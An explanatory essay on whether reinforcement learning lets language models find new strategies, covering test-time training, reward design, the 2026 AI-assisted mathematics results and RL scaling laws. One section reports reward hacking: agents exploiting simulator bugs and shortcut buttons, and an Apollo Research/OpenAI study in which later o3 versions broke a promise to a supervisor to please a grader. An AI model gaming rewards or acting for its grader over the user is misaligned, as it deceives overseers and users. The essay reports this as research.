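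The best upper bound from human work was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover then lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, using an asymmetric construction rather than a symmetric one like AlphaEvolve's. But the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the starting model, without TTT-Discover's training, gave 0.380906. This beat AlphaEvolve's bound and achieved more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over it. The starting model could therefore produce a new result, given enough attempts and an evaluator to pick the best.

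Training contributed more on a task in programming graphics chips. The aim was to write the fastest possible *kernel*, a small program that performs one basic operation, for a calculation used in protein structure prediction. The researchers switched off training and the reuse of earlier solutions separately, with the same number of attempts each time:

| Method | Trains on the problem | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
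|---|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | – | – | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | yes | yes | 1,203 |
| Search only | no | yes | 2,061 |
| Training only | yes | no | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts | no | no | 5,352 |

Reusing saved solutions made the larger difference, probably because each one earns its own reward, so the model doesn't have to get every improvement right in one attempt. Training barely helped without reuse, but with reuse it cut the time by another 42% and beat the best human entry. The training objective also mattered. With reuse and the usual objective of a high average reward, the best time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with no training.

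These are single runs, and the researchers say that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. The advantage of training also varied by problem. On a task that involved cleaning up genetic data, an open version of AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 points of TTT-Discover's scores of 0.71 and 0.73, and on a pure mathematics problem TTT-Discover did not match AlphaEvolve's record. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* is still among the clearest evidence that updating a model's parameters during a search can find solutions that the search would otherwise miss. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes a cheaper version that trains only a small model to suggest high-level changes and leaves the large model, which writes the solutions, unchanged.

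The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed the winning program and found that its strategy resembled those of the best human entries but was carried out better, by merging more operations into a single pass. In Boden's terms, this is exploration of a known style. They also noted that the program stores some numbers at lower precision. The competition's rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in real use. This is a typical weakness of using measured performance as a reward, because the evaluator checks only what its designers thought to measure.

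TTT-Discover also needs a reward that rises gradually, such as speed. A conjecture is either proved or not, so the method gets no reward for partial progress. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is to handle problems with pass-or-fail rewards like this.

### Simulators, experiments and judges

Rewards are less reliable where a program can't measure the real goal. In the genetic task, the true levels of gene activity were unknown, so the evaluator hid part of the data and scored how well a cleaned-up version of the rest predicted it. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result for the researchers, warned that a better score on such measures may not lead to new biological insight.

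Real experiments avoid this problem, but they are slow. If each of TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts needed a one-day experiment, a laboratory running 100 at a time would need more than eight months. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require manual experiments. A simulator is much faster, but the model may learn a strategy that works only in the simulator.

Many questions have no measurable outcome, only a reference answer written by a person. Checking answers by matching their text to the reference is too strict. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the example of whether quantum physics is deterministic. If the reference answer is "No", a typical rule-based verifier gives no credit for "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

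Their alternative uses the language model itself as the judge, scoring an answer by how likely the model would be to produce the reference answer after giving that one. For a question whose answer is 14, the correct response scored 0.752, 94 scored almost zero, and 13 scored 0.313, so a wrong answer earned credit for being close to the right number. On general questions, this reward still trained models better on average than exact matching or a separate verifier model did. More importantly for new strategies, the method rewards agreement with the reference answer, so it would penalise a better one.

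### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers could avoid unreliable judges if practice in mathematics also made models better at open-ended work. A controlled study tested this. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of the same base models on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimiser, and varied only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward model had learned from human preferences and never saw a reference answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the main results were as follows, with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measuring how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a comparison model:

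| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier also improved conversation, by 45% as much as conversation training did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More checkable data may not make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

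Training on conversation, with no check of whether answers were right, improved performance in mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did. Training with the verifier did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on three years of the AIME. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning. It is also plausible that the base model already had most of the ability and any reasonable reward brought it out, as the sharpening view would predict.

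A language model scored the answers on the conversation benchmarks, so the gains show that the models produced answers a judge rated more highly, which is what the reward model trained them to do. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. The study used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and short, single answers, and it gives little indication of whether a strategy discovered in mathematics would help a model run a company or plan an experiment.

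### When the unexpected strategy is unwanted

An optimiser reinforces whatever scores well, including strategies that exploit a flaw in the reward or the environment. Researchers call such exploitation *reward gaming* or *reward hacking*. The same process also produces useful discoveries, and people tell the two apart by what the designers wanted.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019), two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and the reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. Nobody had planned for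 the ramp climbing or the box riding. Observers admired the first as tool use and regarded the second as exploiting a bug, but the same reward rule applied to both.

Sometimes an agent learns a trick that earns less than doing the task properly. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned rewards for satisfying simulated needs and also had an easy button to press that reset those needs. They learned to press the button and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned more. Early in training, an easy trick succeeds far more often than a long solution, so training reinforces the trick first. The researchers then used an automated search to find a better reward. When they added a free reset button that had not existed during that search, agents trained on the new reward did worse than agents rewarded for the task alone.

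A language model can go further, because it can reason about how its work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models act on what they believe the grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model that acts to please the grader behaves the same as one that acts to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

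Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
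| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference rose from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style across 14 programming evaluations. The models' choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents contrasted two authorities that were not graders, so it is unlikely that the later versions had merely become more responsive to the documents in general.

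Pleasing an examiner is a familiar human strategy that would have appeared many times in the base model's training data. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened something the model had already learned, while still producing behaviour its developers did not intend.

Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow because attending to the grader works on many tasks. Suppose training is split equally among 100 kinds of task, and two habits start out equally common. A trick that helps with one kind of task is reinforced in 1% of the training, while guessing what the grader will reward may help in all of it. Even if the trick gives ten times as much advantage where it applies, guessing would get ten times as much reinforcement overall. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training allows reasoning about the reward to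 dominate even if it starts out very rare. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but did not find the same effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result. It is still a reason not to assume that every RLVR run teaches a model to please its grader.

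## Whether the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are new strategies, and whether reinforcement learning produced them

A model has less room in mathematics to succeed merely by pleasing its grader, because experts or a proof checker can examine every step afterwards. In 2026 language models settled a series of open problems, some of them famous. Nobody had published solutions to these problems before, but it is harder to judge how new the ideas in the models' solutions are. We also can't tell from the results alone how much reinforcement learning contributed.

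### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges is then one unit from 12 others. With a spacing of 1/65, it is one unit from 36 others.

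A finer grid needs more points before most of them are far enough from an edge, so the improvement comes slowly. Erdős's best grids have about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was unavoidable, so that no arrangement of a very large number of points could have n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed positive ε, however small.

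In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where ε is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014. At that value, a millionfold increase in points raises the guaranteed number of partners per point by only about 20%, but the conjecture ruled out any such ε.

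The point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length one. The prime 13 factors in the same way, so using both primes gives more unit steps but requires a grid spacing of 1/65. Erdős kept this number system and added more and more primes, which makes the grid finer and finer.

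OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system. A *number field* is a system made by adding a solution of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. Adding √2, for example, gives the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. The field's *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two here. In a field of high degree, an ordinary prime can split into many factors. These come in pairs, like 2 + i and 2 − i, and each pair gives another choice when building a unit step. The number of unit steps can therefore grow exponentially with the degree while the denominators stay the same.

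The algebraic integers in a number field of degree 2f form a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. In the fields it uses, a number of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in every coordinate. A unit step from a lattice point that is not too close to the region's edge therefore stays inside the region, so both endpoints appear in the plane, one unit apart.

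Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reduce the proof to a comparison of two growth rates. The number of points N is at most A^f, and twice the number of unit distances is at least B^f, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, then

number of unit distances ≥ ½ · N^(log B / log A)

and the exponent is a fixed number above 1. If A were 100 and B were 110, for example, it would be about 1.02 for every f. To make B larger than A, there must be enough unit steps compared with how thinly the lattice points are spread, and this has to stay true as the degree grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build endless towers of number fields, each containing the one before, and their theory supplies fields with the required properties.

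The model was built for general-purpose reasoning. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it a system for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. AlphaProof, by contrast, had a search built for formal proofs. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the presentation.

### How new the idea was

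Most of the tools were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues point out that number theorists had used small primes and a similar counting argument to find special elements of number fields, and that coding theorists had long used lattices from infinite towers. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

Sawin explains why people would have been unlikely to reach this result by gradual improvement. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace his number system with a single, more complicated one and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever number system one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger ones would help. A search that kept only improvements would also have stalled at Erdős's bound.

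Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a human would have had to meet to make the discovery. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields were worth exploring at length, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the argument. None of these conditions is extraordinary, but few people are likely to have met all four.

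Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. For this proof, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample and the next would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, which is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Even if an expert needed more hints than these, Gowers thinks the total would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related distinct distances problem would have needed a good deal more, because it brought in several surprising ideas from elsewhere.

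The first term in Gowers's formula works much like coverage. A model guessing at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a 10-bit hint and about a trillion to find a 40-bit hint. A model that has learned which kinds of hint are usually worth trying needs fewer. This suggests why AI systems might do well on problems with short but unpopular hints before they do well on problems that need several unfamiliar ideas.

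Arul Shankar, another contributor to the companion paper, gives the model more credit, concluding that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He found that the model's reasoning focused mostly on constructing a counterexample and went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more modest in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". According to the same article, outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so it is hard to know how directly the model arrived at the idea.

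Shankar and Bubeck may not disagree much, since an original combination can consist entirely of familiar tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but adds that nobody had a reason to bring them together. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests the step was not obvious. He had looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree and had thought of letting the degree increase, but found this daunting because there were so many ways to set up the construction.

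In Boden's terms, the disproof is mainly combinational, with considerable exploration, and it doesn't change the rules of geometry or number theory. It is still excellent work by human standards. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

By July, a very different counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps defined by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume at each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map must have an inverse that is also made of polynomials. Anyone can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence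 Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Blind trial of many candidates is therefore unlikely to explain the discovery, though the model may still have used known methods to narrow the search.

### The October release

Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky. On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection of results, most of which were not counterexamples.

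*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. Only 78 of these were counterexamples. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

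The most celebrated result was a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. The Riemann zeta function is a function of a complex number, and its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from well-understood exceptions, the zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only thin regions at the edges of the range, which narrow as the imaginary part grows.

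As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, this is about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that even the weaker result has most of the consequences number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

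Yet the proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues also rate its originality low. They note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

The quasi-Riemann proof recombined existing ideas, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would require new concepts. For the sharpening debate, this means that a model limited to recombining human ideas won't necessarily fail on the hardest problems. If there is a limit to this approach, it is higher than number theorists believed, and experts evidently can't tell in advance which problems recombination will solve.

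Another result in the release avoided an obstacle that had stopped mathematicians. In 1970 they completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. The obvious approach was to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. OpenAI's model settled the question without such a definition, in a proof that relies on two other new results from the same release. This is closer to what people usually mean by a new strategy than carrying out the standard plan more accurately would be.

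For most of the other results, it is too early to say which ideas are new, partly because of how OpenAI wrote them up. A recombination of known ideas looks more original than it is when a paper leaves out its sources. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that mathematicians who prove a theorem should tell readers which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI's papers don't attribute ideas properly. Wood had raised the same problem about the unit distance proof.

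### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accept it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The theorem is therefore proved, but there is not yet a readable account of why it holds.

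Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect the solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. So far, a connection looks likelier. After a very early look at the proof, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seems to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields.

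In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth. He sorted the files of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five. When one of its steps used another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share. Zador compares the approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov by searching far deeper than a person could, but adds that the search in mathematics is wide as well as deep.

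The measurement is rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and an automatic analysis sorted each file by its name and the names of the results inside. The proof's length may also exaggerate its breadth, since a shorter version might need far fewer fields. Alpöge admits that he made little effort to keep it short, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

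Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. The two are more alike in the shock they caused than in what people have learned from them. Go professionals could improve by studying the programs' moves, but nobody has yet extracted a usable idea from the Riemann proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians are also checking a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, comparing the two proofs would help show whether Claude took a route that people would have taken anyway.

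The proof was also a joint effort. Alpöge started from a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude towards combining two of the ideas in it, one of which was itself new. Claude then did much of the advanced work in areas that Alpöge didn't know well, and by his account it "far outpaced" him near the end. Even if the central idea turns out to be original, it may be hard to tell whether Alpöge or Claude had it.

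Some of the year's discoveries came from carrying out a known strategy. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published an AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time even without an outside force. Tao notes that the proof follows one of the expected approaches, building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies nearby.

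### Research that a proof checker can't settle

The results are less impressive outside mathematics. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

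Mathematicians also report that the proofs reuse existing ideas, so the two kinds of evidence agree on this point. They differ mainly on reliance on first attempts. In August, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude improved a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros have a real part of 1/2, an improvement that Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 unsuccessful ideas along the way and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches.

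The difference is probably partly because failures are easier to see in mathematics. When a step doesn't follow, the model has a reason to try something else. The models Epoch tested often preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model that can't recognise a better answer gains little from producing more answers. These results come from one organisation's tasks, graded against its own standard, so they don't settle how well models do research in general. But they are evidence against inferring from the proofs that models now find new strategies in every field where they are used.

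### What could have produced the discoveries

None of this shows that reinforcement learning produced the discoveries, because the base model may already have been able to find solutions that no one had recorded. At least four factors could explain results like these, and they probably worked together.

Pretraining supplied the knowledge needed for the unit distance proof, which depends on parts of number theory that few geometers know. The model was trained on the literature of every field, which covers both subjects. Gowers thinks that this encyclopaedic knowledge, together with having more time than people do, gives AI an advantage on certain kinds of problem. If he is right, much of the credit belongs to pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate human text.

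Reinforcement learning may have made the models more persistent, since R1-Zero's attempts grew much longer as it was trained this way. Tsimerman thinks AI systems have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed, which sounds like the same persistence. But a model can also learn to persist by imitating long examples of reasoning.

Under Bloom's conditions, a modest change in a model's habits could make a solution much easier to find. The prompt met the first condition by giving the model the problem to work on. Suppose that a base model meets each of the other three 10% of the time, independently. It would then meet all three once in 1,000 attempts on average. If reinforcement learning on other problems raised each chance to 50%, it would meet all three once in eight attempts. A solution that would have taken many attempts to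 find would become easy to find, even though the training added no idea that the base model lacked. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace them with measured ones.

Test-time compute is another possible cause. The model wrote hundreds of pages before it solved the unit distance problem, and OpenAI later published a chart of how often its models solve it with different amounts of test-time compute. The chart is useful evidence about search, but separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would require running the same test on the base model, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe doing so.

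For the October release, Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. They estimate, very roughly, that this amounts to between 1 and 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. That is too little to run the swarms of 10,000 agents used on some earlier problems, but it still allows a lot of searching. Yue and colleagues gave base models 1,024 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each, or up to about 17 million tokens per problem. The October budgets are therefore in the range where base models often caught up with their trained versions. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and it probably took far more computation.

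A model can also look more reliable than it is when it tries many problems and the public hears mainly about the ones it solves. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one. This selection effect doesn't explain how the model solved the problem, and it explains less of the October release, where the success rate was about 9% over all the problems posed.

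Developers have disclosed too little to weigh these causes against each other. OpenAI published the prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. An expert guided the model on the Riemann proof, so that guidance is another possible cause.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could find out much more by running different versions of one model on the same open problems, changing one thing at a time.

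| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Size and training text of the base model | Reinforcement learning recipe, tokens per problem |
| Reinforcement learning | Base model and copies saved at several points in training | Pretraining, tokens per problem |
| Test-time compute | Tokens per problem, from thousands to many millions | Model version |
| Guidance from people | Expert hints or none | Model version, tokens per problem |

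To limit selection bias, the developer would fix the list of problems in advance and report every failure. The most informative comparison is between the base model and the fully trained one at equal numbers of tokens. If the base model eventually solves most of the same problems, reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of tokens needed to make the discoveries. If it solves almost none and additional tokens have stopped helping, the discoveries were out of its reach within that budget.

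A base model may fail only because it hasn't learned to work on a problem for hours, so the experiment also needs a copy trained to write long reasoning by imitation, without rewards. If that copy did as well as the fully trained model, the success would be due to long reasoning rather than trial and error. The base model should also have a fair way to search, such as saving partial results and returning to them, since nobody expects one unbroken attempt to produce a 199-page proof like that of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

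Checking the attempts would be harder than generating them. At Leech and colleagues' estimated prices, one run over all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, if unsolved problems cost as much as solved ones. But 1,000 attempts at a problem could contain hundreds of plausible wrong proofs, and no group of experts would read them all. The developer could require proofs in Lean, but that would disadvantage a base model that writes Lean badly. Otherwise, a separate model would have to translate the attempts into Lean without repairing the mathematics.

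The experiment also requires models trained before the solutions were published, because the training data of newer base models may include those solutions. Outsiders don't have such versions of the models behind these discoveries. Researchers could use a fully open model such as OLMo 3, but it might be too weak to solve any of the open problems, even with reinforcement learning.

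## Why developers build larger systems and spend more on reinforcement learning

Developers are already spending without waiting for an experiment like this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Sharpening alone can be worth a lot of money, so spending on this scale doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new strategies. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, and any mistake ruins the job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. Customers would pay far more for the more reliable agent, even if it had no strategy that the other lacked.

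### Returns that developers can forecast

For pretraining, developers have long had a formula for what more computation buys. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its training text and the computation grow. The best-known version of the law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

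L is the average penalty per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so ten times as many parameters, or ten times as much text, cuts the corresponding term roughly in half.

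The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the 2022 work found that size and text should grow about equally. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore allows about ten times as much of each and roughly halves the avoidable error. Returns diminish steeply, but a developer can estimate them from cheap runs before paying for an expensive one. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends using the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss cannot be used to forecast the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows.

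Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for that later stage. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one hour on one AI chip, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps they measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

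R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is now the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2, its progress looks like this:

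| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28% | – |
| 5,000 | 40% | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 52% | 12 points |
| 20,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 points |
| 40,000 | 59.4% | 1.7 points |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The model's performance stayed close to the prediction. The full run used about six times as many GPU-hours as ProRL's.

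Many popular techniques changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling itself. Others raised it; for example, doing one calculation at higher numerical precision lifted the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer responses and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results, so a developer who can only do short runs may choose the wrong methods. Large developers therefore have an advantage in choosing methods as well as in the size of their final runs.

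Forecasts for reinforcement learning have a shorter range than those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted past results closely, and their predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning. ScaleRL's longest forecast for the smaller model also covered only a doubling. Forecasts of this range help developers decide whether to extend a run, but give little idea of what a hundredfold increase would achieve.

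ScaleRL's ceiling is a limit on the average success rate on one collection of problems, not on what a model can discover. The average can rise because new problems become solvable, but it can also rise while some problems become unsolvable, as in the earlier two-problem example. A smooth curve gives developers good reason to spend, but it could come from sharpening, new abilities or both.

### What a stronger starting model saves

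A model that succeeds with probability p per attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. That is 100 attempts at a 1% success rate and 10,000 at 0.01%. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, the first success takes about a million tokens at the higher rate and 100 million at the lower one.

A larger model also costs more per token. If ten times as many parameters make each attempt ten times as expensive, the larger model has to succeed more than ten times as often to be cheaper per success. Raising the success rate from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold gain, which is more than enough, but raising it from 20% to 60% only triples it. The economic case for a larger starting model is therefore strongest on very hard problems.

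Khatri and colleagues have some direct evidence. They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using one sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in design, though, and the comparison leaves out the extra cost of pretraining Scout. A developer who trains many versions from one base model can spread that cost over all of them.

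A strong base model makes reinforcement learning more productive, so developers have reason to invest in both stages. It is hard to find out how they divide their computing between the two. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used to pretrain its base model. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

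Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, spent more on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than it cost to pretrain the base model. The article concludes that leading developers now generally spend more on post-training than on pretraining, but one company's disclosure can't establish that. The best public evidence gives only a range, from under 4% in early 2025 to more than the pretraining budget for at least one model about a year later.

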